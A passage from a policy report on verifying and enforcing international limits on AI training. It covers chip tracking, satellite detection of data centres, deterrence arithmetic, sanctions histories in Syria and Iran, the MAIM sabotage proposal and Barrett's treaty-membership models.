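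The operator must also account for the rest of the chips' time. A site with 10,000 H100s has 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. If the operator can show what the chips did for 95% of that time, 360,000 chip-hours remain unexplained. At 50% utilisation, the chips could perform 6.4 × 10²³ FLOP in that time, so two months of such gaps would be enough to cross the MIRI draft's limit of 10²⁴. Crossing a limit of 10²⁶ would take thirteen years, so the operator's records would need to be far more exact under the stricter limit.

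Network taps could make a data centre's records harder to fake. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes placing taps where a data centre connects to the outside world. They would store the time and a hash (a short digital fingerprint) of everything that passes in or out. If inspectors later asked, the operator would have to produce declared work that matches the hashes. MIRI's *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* describes a similar arrangement in which inspectors examine randomly chosen records on isolated computers. Neither design requires a processor that both sides trust, which removes one of the harder problems, but they would not help with undeclared data centres.

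Scher and Thiergart also favour limiting how fast data can leave a group of chips. A group of 128 chips, for example, could have fast internal links but only a slow link to everything else. The slow link could carry text to and from customers, but not the much larger volume of data that chips exchange when they train a big model together. Inspectors would not need to see the operator's code.

The chips themselves could provide the most precise checks by logging their work and confirming their location. Each chip would sign its reports with a secret key. The H100 already has such a key, but Scher and Thiergart doubt that it would be secure against a determined government with physical access to the chip. A government might also distrust the other side's chip designers, as Chinese officials did over Nvidia's H20.

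### Which methods are ready in 2026

The methods that rely on people are mostly ready and the ones that rely on new technology mostly aren't.

| Method | What it could reveal | State in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Chip register, inspectors, cameras | Chips missing from known sites | Usable now, if states grant access |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Anything the staff know | Usable now, reliability uncertain |
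| National intelligence | Hidden sites, secret orders | Usable now, hard to share as proof |
| Network taps and power sensors | Work that doesn't match declarations | Designs and prototypes |
| Rerunning declared training | False accounts of a training run | Needs a cluster both sides trust |
| Security features in chips | A chip's location and work | Basic versions exist, probably not secure against a state |

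Scher and Thiergart want checks that make a forbidden training run take more than a hundred times as long, because a government might spend billions of dollars on cheating. They also point out that physical access can replace missing technology. If inspectors can't tell what a chip is doing, they can ask to see everything that runs on it or have it switched off. That makes an agreement possible sooner, but the parties lose much more secrecy and business.

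Forecasts have continued to put the technology a year or two away. In November 2024, Scher and Thiergart thought that engineers could design and test one kind of secure add-on processor in under two years, and that mass-producing and installing it might take another year. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Verification for International AI Governance* estimated that reliable checks on data centres could be ready within a few years, given serious effort. In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published Plan A, a scenario in which the United States and China monitor each other's AI development. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), written by a contributor to the plan, the monitoring technology would take one to two years to prepare. These estimates cover somewhat different devices, but together they suggest that nobody has yet made a serious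 effort to develop the technology.

Whistleblowing needs legal protections but no new technology. The UN's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) lists protection for employees as one route to verification and warns that companies' own reports can't replace outside checks. Legal protection will be of little use in a country whose government is itself violating the restrictions. Baker and colleagues discuss ways to shield informants from their own state, but they concede that the value of whistleblowing depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are.

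### Looking for chips that nobody declared

Koopmanschap and Barten divide enforcement into three problems: stopping violations at monitored data centres, making sure new chips go only to monitored ones, and finding existing chips elsewhere. They sorted the measures in eight proposals by problem, and the largest group addresses the first.

They expect the parties to be able to handle monitored sites and new chips, because both have a crude fallback. Inspectors who distrust their instruments can have a data centre's power cut, and if they can't track a factory's output, the factory can stop production. Hidden data centres have no such fallback. But if the controls on new chips work, the hidden stock of chips can't grow after the agreement starts, so the search mostly has to succeed only once.

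Investigators looking for hidden data centres would begin with paperwork. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Of the other 4.5 million, about 1.1 million are in China and 3.4 million belong to smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace many of these 3.4 million too, which would leave on the order of a million chips unaccounted for. That is enough for twenty clusters of 50,000, though nobody has shown that any such cluster exists.

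Knowing who owns chips doesn't reveal where they are. Epoch AI has located the buildings that hold only about 15% of the chips, although it looked only for large sites and used only public sources. Governments could do much better by ordering companies to open their records. The AI Futures Project estimates that the United States and China together could find 98.5% of existing chips. If that is right, about 300,000 chips would remain hidden. The group calculates that a country with that many hidden chips would need more than a decade to turn them into a decisive advantage, so it regards the gap as tolerable for an agreement that lasts about ten years. The gap would be much less tolerable under the MIRI draft, because 300,000 H100s could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in under two hours.

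### What satellites can see

Large AI data centres are easy to see from above. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* describes the signs analysts look for, such as big flat-roofed halls, electrical substations, rows of backup generators and clusters of cooling fans. In case studies of a site in the United Arab Emirates and xAI's Colossus in Memphis, the images sometimes contradicted what the companies had announced. The method suits sites of at least 50 to 100 megawatts. It can't show how many chips a site contains or what type they are.

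Koopmanschap and Barten put the lower limit of reliable detection at about 10 megawatts, roughly the power that 10,000 H100-equivalents use. They base this on an open test of software that picks out data centres in satellite pictures. The software found every site above 10 megawatts and missed all four below, which are too few to show much about how quickly detection gets worse. The main clue is cooling equipment. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents needs far more of it than other buildings of its size. The cooling for 1,000 looks like that of a hospital or a hotel, and 100 fit in a shipping container.

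The table adds how long a cluster of each size would take to reach two possible treaty limits, at 50% utilisation.

| H100-equivalents | Approximate power | Detection if nobody hides it | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP | Time to 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 megawatts | Reliable | 6 hours | 23 days |
| 10,000 | 10 megawatts | Mostly reliable | 2 days | 8 months |
| 1,000 | 1 megawatt | Poor | 23 days | 6 years |
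| 100 | 0.1 megawatts | Very poor | 8 months | 64 years |

The clusters that satellites tend to miss are mostly too slow to reach a limit of 10²⁶ FLOP in a practical amount of time, but a cluster of 1,000 chips could exceed a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in less than a month without anyone noticing the building.

Electricity records help to narrow the search, but inspectors would still have many buildings to rule out. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide above 10 megawatts, and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts. If a screening method wrongly flagged 1% of 30,000 sites, inspectors would have 300 false alarms to visit, which is more than the number of commercial plants the OPCW inspects in a year.

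All this assumes that the owner isn't trying to hide the data centre. If a government is, Koopmanschap and Barten don't rule out secret sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they think 100,000 would be difficult. In *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026) say that underwater data centres are a comparatively unlikely hiding place and would be most visible during construction and maintenance.

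Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge several limits to their work. The figure of 10,000 comes from a single study based on open sources. It shows that detection is possible at that size, but not how small a site a determined search could find. Intelligence agencies have better satellites, intercepted messages and informants, so the true figure may be lower. On the other hand, the analysis leaves out consumer graphics cards and treats active concealment only briefly. It also leaves out the law, commercial interests and sovereignty, any of which might stop inspectors before technical limits do. It doesn't cover how China and the United States would check each other's enforcement, or what happens after someone finds a violation.

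Military sites could be the most serious political obstacle. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) warns that governments may keep many AI chips in secret military data centres and refuse to open them. Even an honest government could not then prove that it was complying. Barnett's best precedent is START, under which American and Russian inspectors visited the other country's nuclear missile bases. This is encouraging, but those inspectors mostly counted large objects, while an AI inspector might have to learn what a military computer was doing.

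### Why hidden sites can get smaller

As algorithms improve, a hidden site can get smaller each year and still pose the same danger. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, the rate Scher and colleagues use, a model that takes 10,000 H100-equivalents today would take about 3,300 in a year, 1,100 in two years, 370 in three and 120 in four. The site needed would shrink from one that satellites usually find to one that fits in a couple of shipping containers.

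The newest estimate, about 2.5-fold a year, is close to threefold but very uncertain. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, combined four estimates in October to get this central rate, with a range from 1.5-fold to 7.5-fold. The most heavily used of the four measures how fast the compute needed to run a model, not to train one, has fallen. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025), which also counts gains from post-training, estimates 3.5-fold. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) cites an estimate of sixfold but uses threefold in its own calculation to be conservative.

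Some estimates are far higher. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) compares individual models that reached similar scores with different amounts of training. Its estimates range from twofold to 400-fold a year, with a median of around tenfold, but the paper describes the method as quite unreliable because it had so little data. Barnett gives a range of threefold to 60-fold from several studies.

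| Yearly fall in compute needed | 10,000 H100-equivalents after two years | After four years | Time for 100,000 to fall to 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 1,600 | 260 | 2.5 years |
| 3-fold | 1,100 | 120 | 2.1 years |
| 3.5-fold | 820 | 67 | 1.8 years |
| 6-fold | 280 | 8 | 1.3 years |
| 10-fold | 100 | 1 | 1 year |

The last column is probably the most useful for a negotiator. If a dangerous model takes 100,000 H100-equivalents when an agreement starts, satellites offer decent protection for only one to two and a half years. After that, the parties have to depend on chip records, informants and intelligence.

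These rates come from years in which companies were expanding their research as fast as they could. Tadepalli estimates that the staff of leading laboratories has grown about 2.4-fold a year. A treaty that restricted research would presumably slow the decline. If the number of chips needed for a given model fell 1.7-fold a year instead of threefold, a model that needs 10,000 chips today would still need about 1,200 after four years, rather than 120. But rules written for human researchers may do little to slow research by AI systems.

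Other trends also make inspection harder. Newer chips do more with the same electricity, so a given amount of compute fits in a smaller building. Researchers are also getting better at training one model across several distant sites, which is one reason Scher and Thiergart prefer to track chips. A chip that inspectors have tracked since it left the factory stays in the records however small its data centre is. This works only if the records begin early enough, but millions of chips are already in use without a common register.

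### How long the parties have

Barnett concludes that nobody can say in advance when governments would lose the ability to restrain AI at all. Researchers don't know how many untracked chips would be too many, and before a developer trains a model, they don't know what it will be able to do. He says some losses would be harder to undo than others. A state that refuses inspectors can later admit them, but chips that have spread to thousands of small owners are difficult to gather up again, and a published algorithm is almost impossible to take back.

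The same goes for a dangerous model, which needs only a few chips to run. Developers routinely make many copies of the weights during training, and there is no known way to prove to another government that every copy has been deleted or destroyed. Inspectors who arrive after a forbidden run has finished may therefore be too late, even if they find the right building. Barnett recommends that governments start tracking chips now, while most are still in a few large data centres, and encourage small buyers to rent chips rather than buy them. This would be a small burden compared with a halt, though smaller companies might dislike depending on a few large ones.

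Detection may also need to be faster the longer a pause lasts. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) presents an economic model of two rival countries that have paused AI development, one of them six months behind the other. If the country that is behind starts cheating when the pause begins, it needs 12 months to catch up, so its rival has that long to notice and respond. But the model assumes that both countries keep adding chips for permitted uses, doubling their compute every six months. If the cheating starts two years into the pause, catching up could take only 5.7 months.

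The shorter the response time, the more monitoring the parties need to deter cheating, and eventually the monitoring costs more than the agreement is worth to them. In Gan's main example, that happens after about 19 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends the limit to nearly 32 months, while doubling it means the agreement is never worth the cost. If the trailing country has as much compute as the leader, it can catch up in 4.4 months instead of 12, and deterring it takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring.

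Gan presents these numbers as an illustration, and several of the assumptions are debatable. The model assumes that the country that is behind develops at full speed, but a country cheating with only a small hidden cluster would presumably need longer. A treaty could also slow the growth in compute by capping chip production, as two of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten reviewed would do. Still, an inspection system that takes a year to confirm a violation could be fast enough when an agreement starts but too slow to be useful two years later.

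## Punishing violators: sanctions, sabotage and force

Inspectors can report a forbidden training run, but they can't punish anyone for it. Whether a government risks cheating depends on how it expects other countries to respond.

### When cheating pays

In the simplest model of deterrence, a government keeps to a limit if:

gain from cheating < chance of detection × loss that follows

Suppose a country could earn $30 billion from a secret training run (all figures in this example are invented). If the other parties have a 60% chance of detecting the run, the punishment must cost the country more than $50 billion to deter it. Tariffs could plausibly impose a loss of that size on a large economy. At a 20% chance of detection, the loss must exceed $150 billion. The required loss doubles if the other parties punish only half the violations they detect.

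The calculation changes greatly if a violator could gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough to dominate every other country. If a government values that advantage at $20 trillion, roughly a year of China's economic output, and faces a 60% chance of detection, it is deterred only if being caught would cost it more than $33 trillion. Sanctions that shrank China's economy by 5% for ten years would cost it about $10 trillion. The winner might not even lose that much, since it could force other countries to lift the sanctions.

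Punishment is more promising if the other parties can stop the project before it finishes. The cheater then gets the prize only if nobody notices, and the condition becomes:

(1 − chance of detection) × gain < chance of detection × loss

| Chance of detection | Loss needed if the cheater keeps the $20 trillion prize | Loss needed if the others stop the project in time |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | $33 trillion | $13 trillion |
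| 90% | $22 trillion | $2.2 trillion |
| 99% | $20 trillion | $0.2 trillion |

Sanctions are therefore enough only if detection is very likely and someone can also halt the work.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, likewise argue that enforcement would need to be very strong and might have to respond to quite small violations, but they found few concrete proposals for such enforcement. They also doubt that the gain from racing is as certain as many people assume, because a developer that rushes may lose control of its AI before it can dominate anyone. If a government sees only a one in ten chance of winning the $20 trillion, its expected gain falls to $2 trillion. If it thinks superintelligence would probably kill everyone, it has no reason to cheat. A government that signed under pressure and thinks the danger is exaggerated is the hardest to deter.

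### Who can punish a violator

Treaty bodies have few penalties of their own. The IAEA's board can refer a country to the UN Security Council, and the members of the OPCW can suspend a country's voting rights. The Security Council can order all UN members to impose sanctions and can authorise force, but the United States, China, Russia, Britain and France can each veto its decisions.

A permanent member of the UN Security Council can veto sanctions or force even when it is a party to the dispute. The UN Charter requires parties to abstain only when the Council votes on a peaceful settlement. In 1986 the International Court of Justice ruled that the United States had acted illegally by arming rebels in Nicaragua and mining the country's harbours. The United States then vetoed a resolution calling on it to comply.

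If the United States or China broke a limit on AI, the other parties would have to respond without the UN Security Council. International law lets them suspend some of their own obligations to the violator, such as promises about tariffs, but it doesn't let them use force as a penalty. Under Article 60 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, they can also suspend the treaty itself after a serious breach. If American inspectors discovered a secret Chinese training run, Washington's easiest response would be to resume its own training. Threatening to do so might deter China if China valued the limit, but carrying out the threat would end the limit.

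Economic punishment would be expensive for both countries. In April 2025 the United States raised tariffs on most Chinese goods to 145%. China raised its own to 125% and restricted exports of rare-earth metals and magnets, which American carmakers need. Both governments cut the tariffs a month later.

Patient pressure once worked against a superpower. In 1983 American satellites spotted a huge radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia, where the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty did not allow one. The Soviet government said it was for tracking spacecraft. The United States refused to conclude a new treaty on strategic weapons until the radar was dismantled, and in October 1989 the Soviet foreign minister admitted the violation. The United States could wait six years because the unfinished radar was not an immediate threat, whereas an AI training run would be over in months.

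### Syria: disarmament under threat

On 21 August 2013 Syrian government forces fired rockets filled with sarin into Ghouta, near Damascus. The United States estimated that the attack killed more than 1,400 people. President Obama, who had called chemical weapons a red line a year earlier, prepared air strikes. But Britain's parliament refused to join them, and Congress seemed likely to reject them too. Russia then proposed that its ally Syria hand over the weapons. The United States and Russia agreed on terms on 14 September, and the Security Council endorsed them two weeks later in Resolution 2118.

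The threat of force achieved more than the strikes could have, because bombs can't safely destroy a thousand tonnes of chemicals spread over many sites. The last declared chemicals left Syria by ship in June 2014.

The UN Security Council failed to enforce its ban on Syria's chemical weapons. In Resolution 2118, it warned of sanctions or force if Syria cheated, but imposing them required another vote. Syrian helicopters were dropping chlorine on villages by April 2014. A joint team from the UN and the OPCW blamed the government for several attacks, but Russia and China vetoed sanctions in February 2017. Russia vetoed an extension of the team's mandate that November, so the team closed.

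The United States and its allies eventually used force on their own. On 4 April 2017 sarin killed about 90 people in the Syrian town of Khan Shaykhun, and three days later the United States fired 59 cruise missiles at the airbase the attack came from. After chlorine killed 43 people in Douma a year later, American, British and French forces struck three sites linked to the chemical programme. Investigators have confirmed no sarin attack since the 2017 strike, though the government was winning the war by then and had less need for the weapon. The OPCW's members suspended Syria's voting rights in April 2021.

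The 2013 agreement destroyed most of Syria's chemical weapons stockpile, and three and a half years passed before the next sarin attack that investigators attributed to the government. That was an achievement, but an ally's veto still protected Syria from UN sanctions, even though it had a weak army and a small economy. The United States or China could likewise use its veto to protect a country that hosted a forbidden AI project.

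### Iran: sanctions, a deal and two bombing campaigns

Iran has faced almost every kind of punishment short of occupation. It belongs to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which lets it enrich uranium for peaceful purposes under inspection. In August 2002 an opposition group disclosed an undeclared enrichment plant at Natanz. The IAEA reported Iran to the Security Council in February 2006, and the first UN sanctions followed that December, more than four years after the disclosure.

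| Measure | Direct effect | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| UN, American and European sanctions, 2006–2015 | Cut oil exports by more than half | No visible slowdown in enrichment, but helped produce the 2015 deal |
| Stuxnet, 2009–2010 | Destroyed perhaps 1,000 of 9,000 centrifuges | Months at most |
| Nuclear deal, in effect from January 2016 | Lengthened the time to make one bomb's worth of uranium from 2–3 months to a year | About three and a half years within the limits |
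| Sabotage at Natanz, 2020–2021 | Wrecked centrifuges and cut the power | Probably months, followed by higher enrichment |
| Air strikes, June 2025 | Destroyed or badly damaged three enrichment plants | Added about six months to the time needed to build a bomb |
| War from February 2026 | Hit mostly conventional military targets | No change by May |

Iran's oil exports fell from about 2.5 million barrels a day in 2011 to 1.1 million in 2013. Iran kept enriching uranium, and according to the Cato Institute, an American think tank, its low-enriched stock grew almost tenfold between 2008 and 2013. But a deal became possible because Iranians elected a president in 2013 who promised to get the sanctions lifted, and because the United States dropped its demand that Iran stop enriching altogether.

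Stuxnet was a computer worm widely attributed to the United States and Israel. According to the Institute for Science and International Security's *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant*, it secretly altered the devices that control how fast motors spin, using frequencies that matched Iran's centrifuges. In a later analysis reported by the Pakistani newspaper Dawn, the institute called the effect significant but said Iran had continued to stockpile enriched uranium. Barzashka (2013) argues in *Are Cyber-Weapons Effective?* that the evidence of damage is inconclusive and that the attack may have benefited Iran on balance.

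The 2015 deal delayed Iran's nuclear programme for longer than any of the attacks did. Iran shipped out almost all its enriched uranium, removed about two thirds of its centrifuges and accepted closer inspection. Critics fairly objected that the deal's main restrictions would expire after ten to fifteen years. The United States left in May 2018 and restored its sanctions, although inspectors kept reporting that Iran was within the limits. With sanctions back, Iran had much less reason to comply, and it began to exceed the limits in July 2019.

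The negotiators had also found a way around the veto. If a party complained of a serious violation, the old UN sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted, and any permanent member could veto that vote. Britain, France and Germany used this "snapback" in August 2025, and the sanctions returned a month later. Russia refused to recognise them, as did China, the main buyer of Iran's oil. An AI treaty could copy the mechanism, which could be used even against the United States or China if both accepted it in advance. But other countries would still have to be willing to apply the sanctions.

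Israel probably carried out the sabotage at Natanz in 2020 and 2021. Days after the second attack, Iran started enriching uranium to 60%, close to the 90% that weapons normally use.

Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites on 13 June 2025, and the United States joined on 21 June. Early estimates of the damage varied widely. Davenport (2025), in *Israel and U.S. Strike Iran’s Nuclear Program*, reports that the US Defense Intelligence Agency thought the strikes had set Iran back by perhaps a few months, the Pentagon said one to two years, and Israel's atomic energy commission said many years. In May 2026, Slattery, Landay and Banco reported for Reuters that intelligence agencies later estimated that before the strikes Iran would have needed about three to six months to build a bomb, and afterwards nine months to a year. Both periods start when Iran decides to build a bomb, so they don't get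 shorter while Iran waits.

The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026. The estimate was unchanged after two months of war, partly because American forces concentrated on conventional targets. The actual setback could be larger than estimated, since Israel has killed many of Iran's leading nuclear scientists. David Albright, a former inspector, told Slattery and colleagues that "knowledge can't be bombed, but know-how certainly can be destroyed".

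The bombing apparently did not destroy Iran's 60% enriched uranium. Iran had about 440 kilograms of it, enough for about ten bombs after further enrichment. Ynet's *Five months into US-Israeli strike campaign, Iran's nuclear program remains a threat* (2026) says most of it is in cylinders the size of scuba tanks, probably in tunnels at Isfahan that Iranian staff can still reach.

The attacks delayed Iran's nuclear program by about six months, but they also ended the inspectors' access, and the inspectors no longer know where all the uranium is. They had planned to visit a newly declared enrichment plant at Isfahan on the day the 2025 bombing began. In November 2026, the IAEA still didn't know exactly where the plant was or whether it held nuclear material (Reuters, *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says*, 2026). Iran says it can't discuss monitoring while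 it faces military threats (Associated Press, *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed*, 2026). Western governments accuse it of "stonewalling" (Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, 2026).

The countries that used force have also been hurt by it. Iran closed the Strait of Hormuz, which had carried about a fifth of the world's oil. By August the war was draining American weapons stocks and political support, according to *Six months into Iran war, nuclear threat remains, Hormuz is disrupted* (Ben Ari, 2026). After the Republicans lost seats in November's midterm elections, Vice President JD Vance wrote, "The reason we lost is the war."

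The war has not produced a nuclear agreement either. According to Xinhua's *Iran's FM says diplomacy still possible if U.S. shows seriousness* (2026), a ceasefire in April led to a memorandum on 18 June, which gave the United States and Iran 60 days to settle the nuclear programme and the sanctions. They missed the deadline. Asharq Al-Awsat's *US Intelligence Says Military Action Unlikely to Change Iran’s Negotiating Position* (2026) described continuing American strikes in July, so it is unclear whether the fighting had stopped. Arms Control Association's *Trump Casts Doubt on Iran Talks* (2026) quotes President Trump as saying in November that he didn't need a deal. On 5 December Iran's foreign minister said talks were still possible if Washington was serious.

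### How often economic sanctions succeed

The best-known count of sanctions is *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered*, by Gary Hufbauer, Jeffrey Schott and Kimberly Elliott. The 1990 edition covers 115 cases since 1914. They scored how far the target gave in and how much the sanctions contributed, each from 1 to 4, then multiplied the two scores. They counted the 40 cases that reached 9 or more, about 35%, as successes.

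In 1997 the political scientist Robert Pape reviewed the 40 successes and accepted only five, which would put the success rate at about 4%. He judged that force had decided 18 of the others, the target had made no real concession in eight, six were ordinary trade disputes, and three were impossible to judge. Elliott replied that the scores were meant to credit sanctions that worked alongside other pressure, including military pressure.

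Iran shows why it is hard to code sanctions as successes or failures. The sanctions before 2015 count as a failure if the aim was to end enrichment, but as a success, at least until 2018, if the aim was a verified limit. Anyone who records a success must also decide how much credit belongs to the American concession on enrichment.

The 2007 edition has 174 cases and a similar overall success rate. Sanctions worked about half the time when the demand was modest, but only around 30% of the time when the aim was to weaken the target's military. Asking a country to give up a project that might bring it decisive power is a major demand.

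These figures may understate what sanctions can do for a treaty. Governments that would give in to sanctions often give in when threatened with them, so countries mostly end up imposing sanctions on stubborn targets. No dataset records the violations that the threat of sanctions prevents. A later dataset, with more than 1,400 cases from 1945 to 2005, tries to correct part of this by including threats.

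A large economy can also withstand heavy sanctions. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, Western governments froze about $300 billion of its central bank's reserves and restricted much of its trade. Russia's economy shrank by less than 2% that year and grew in the next two, and Russia continued the war. China's economy is roughly eight times as large as Russia's. Refusing to sell chips to a violator is more promising than general sanctions, because it makes the forbidden work harder even if the government never changes its mind.

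### Threatening to sabotage a rival's AI

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes to deter the most dangerous projects by threatening to wreck them. Dan Hendrycks runs the Center for AI Safety, a US nonprofit; Eric Schmidt used to run Google; and Alexandr Wang ran the data company Scale AI when the paper came out. They call the idea Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after mutual assured destruction, the Cold War standoff in which neither superpower could launch a nuclear attack without being destroyed in return.

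They argue that if one country builds and controls a superintelligence, its rivals are at its mercy, and if it loses control, everyone is in danger. Either way, the rivals have a strong reason to disable the project before it finishes. A government that expects sabotage has little to gain by starting. Sabotage removes the gain from violating in the deterrence condition, so it could work where no fine would be large enough.

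The possible attacks form a ladder:

1. Spies read the developers' messages and learn what they are building.
2. Insiders or hackers secretly damage the training process, for example by corrupting data or making chips fail more often.
3. Open cyberattacks shut down a data centre's cooling or a nearby power plant.
4. Missiles or bombs hit the data centre or its power supply.
5. The attacker threatens other things its rival values, outside AI.

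Hendrycks and colleagues think developers can't protect themselves well enough. Nobody can currently defend an above-ground data centre against hypersonic missiles. An underground one could take three to five times as long to build, cost hundreds of billions of dollars and still be vulnerable to hackers and disloyal staff. They argue that MAIM already exists by default and needs only a shared understanding of the situation, not long treaty negotiations. They dismiss a voluntary halt because, they say, states will break treaties without a threat of force. But a treaty can be combined with a threat of force, as the MIRI draft does with its Protective Actions.

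A large data centre is easier to hit than Iran's tunnels, but a company might be able to rebuild it within months. Rebuilding would take much longer if the attacker and its allies also cut off the supply of new chips, at least for a country that can't make its own.

### Would the threat of sabotage keep the peace?

Governments would need to know which projects would provoke an attack. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to disable "destabilizing" projects and leave ordinary AI services alone, but they set no compute threshold. Their closest equivalent to a red line is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research entirely on their own. Full autonomy would probably arrive gradually, and an outsider would struggle to tell when a laboratory had reached it.

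The paper responds that countries should explain the escalation ladder to each other in advance, and that the threat of sabotage gives them leverage to demand inspections. Explaining the ladder makes the punishment clearer but leaves it vague what would trigger it. Inspections would help more, but they require rivals to let each other's inspectors in, which is also the hard part of a treaty.

A rival's progress may also be hard to see. According to *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a standoff of this kind is stable only if each side can see enough of the other's work and can sabotage it. Hendrycks and colleagues are confident that the spying is feasible, and say one unknown flaw in Slack or the iPhone would be enough to watch most AI companies. In the longer run, they hope AI inspectors could check a rival's code and report only whether it breaks the rules.

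Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum are less confident. They expect security at important projects to improve, partly because AI can find and fix software flaws. They point out that algorithms and chips would keep improving after an attack on the largest data centre, so sabotage could delay AI progress but not stop it permanently.

Another difficulty is that secrecy weakens deterrence. The paper recommends quiet attacks partly because training runs often go wrong on their own, so the victim may not notice. But a government that mistakes sabotage for a software bug won't be deterred by it. If the attacker reveals what it did, deterrence improves, but the victim can fix the weakness and has a reason to retaliate.

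The most serious objection is the risk of escalation. If laboratories become too secure to hack, only more drastic measures remain. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum imagine a government that wrongly believes its rival is training a dangerous model at a particular site and fires missiles at it, which could start a nuclear war. Someone in the chain of command may also not know or believe that the other side is serious. Hendrycks and colleagues reply that physical attacks are probably unnecessary. They recommend developing better cyber weapons, and building data centres far from cities so that a strike would kill fewer people.

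Building in remote places would reduce the deaths from a first strike, but it wouldn't limit the retaliation. Iran, which had no nuclear weapons, answered the 2026 attacks with missiles and closed one of the world's main shipping routes. China and the United States could do far worse to each other. Barnett worries that leaders might be unwilling to commit to force at all, but expects that a government frightened enough to restrain its own AI would use force against others. That seems more plausible when the target is a small holdout than when it is a nuclear power.

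Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum don't reject the idea outright, because an unrestrained race would also raise the risk of nuclear war and they can't tell which risk is greater. A standoff might give researchers time to make AI safer. But it might also push each country to train AI for use against the other, which could encourage the power-seeking behaviour that safety researchers fear. Hendrycks and colleagues agree that a standoff shouldn't last for decades. They expect countries that want more capable AI to accept inspections to avoid sabotage.

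## How treaties press non-members to join

A state that never joined a treaty hasn't broken any promise, so the parties can't treat it as a violator. They can still try to make staying outside worse for it than joining. Economists worked out most of the theory for environmental treaties, and one of those, on the ozone layer, now includes every country.

### Why most countries would rather stay outside

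A free rider benefits from others' efforts without contributing. A country that stays out of a climate treaty, for example, benefits as much as the members from reduced warming while keeping its coal plants. The economist Scott Barrett (1998) asked in *A Theory of International Cooperation* how many countries would sign an agreement that no world government can enforce. Such an agreement has to be self-enforcing, meaning no member gains by leaving and no outsider gains by joining.

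Take 100 identical countries. Restraint costs the country that practises it 3.5 and gives every country, including itself, a benefit of 1. (These numbers, and the trade penalties below, are only illustrative.) If k countries restrain themselves:

member's payoff = k − 3.5

outsider's payoff = k

A country acting alone would lose 2.5, so no country starts. But the members of a treaty decide together. With three members, each would get 3 − 3.5 = −0.5, which is worse than doing nothing. With four, each gets 0.5. None of the four wants to leave, because the other three would then give up too and the leaver would get nothing. A fifth country, however, gets 4 by staying out and only 1.5 by joining, so the treaty stops at four members.

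If all 100 countries joined, each would get 96.5. With four members, the 100 countries together get about 4% of the full-membership total, and nearly all of it goes to the non-members.

In Barrett's model, when each country's restraint benefits members and outsiders equally, the number of signatories is the smallest whole number above the cost of restraint divided by its benefit to each country. A treaty can therefore attract every country if the cost is high enough relative to the benefit. With 100 countries, a cost of 99.5 and a benefit of 1, all would sign because the treaty would collapse if even one left, but each would gain only 0.5. Barrett concludes that voluntary agreements attract the whole world mainly when there is little to gain from them.

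He also argues that a treaty that solves free riding also solves cheating. The worst a member can do by cheating is what it would do after leaving, so a threat that keeps it in the treaty should also keep it from cheating. This works only if the other members can detect the cheating, and they may not detect a hidden data centre.

### Adding a trade penalty

Suppose that every member now restricts its trade with outsiders, and that each restriction costs an outsider 0.05. A country deciding whether to join looks at the k others that already have:

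payoff from joining = (k + 1) − 3.5 = k − 2.5

payoff from staying out = k − 0.05k

If k other countries have joined, a country that stays out saves 2.5 but faces a penalty of 0.05k, so joining is better when k is above 50. If only ten others have joined, the penalty is 0.5 and staying out is better. At 50 the two choices are equal. Above 50, the remaining countries gain by joining, and each new member raises the penalty on those still outside. Once all 100 have joined, a country that left would save 2.5 and lose 4.95, so no country leaves or faces the penalty.

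The treaty reaches a tipping point only if the penalty on outsiders is large enough. At 0.02 per member, an outsider facing 99 members would lose only 1.98, which is too little.

The example also flatters trade penalties, because a country that stops trading loses something too. Lecture slides from Ruhr University Bochum (2021) set out a later model by Barrett that counts this loss. If members also lose 0.05 for each outsider they stop trading with, joining pays when:

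k − 2.5 − 0.05 × (99 − k) > k − 0.05k

That requires 75 other members instead of just over 50.

The treaty still has to grow from four members to the tipping point. A common solution is to delay its entry into force until enough countries have ratified it, so that early signatories don't have to restrain themselves alone. Barrett and Dannenberg (2019), in *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods*, tested a similar idea in a laboratory with groups of five people playing for small sums. Players could vote to link trade to contributions to a shared benefit. When one vote was enough to create the link, groups tried it early, but with a high tipping point they failed to coordinate about half the time. When the link needed a majority, and those who voted for it had to contribute, fewer groups tried it. In the groups that did, players contributed at least 97% of the time.

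Governments have more ways to respond than the players did. Barrett and Dannenberg point out that outsiders can impose penalties of their own, and that a promise not to retaliate isn't credible. A coalition that starts too small could end up with a trade war and no treaty.

### When a single outsider can do the harm

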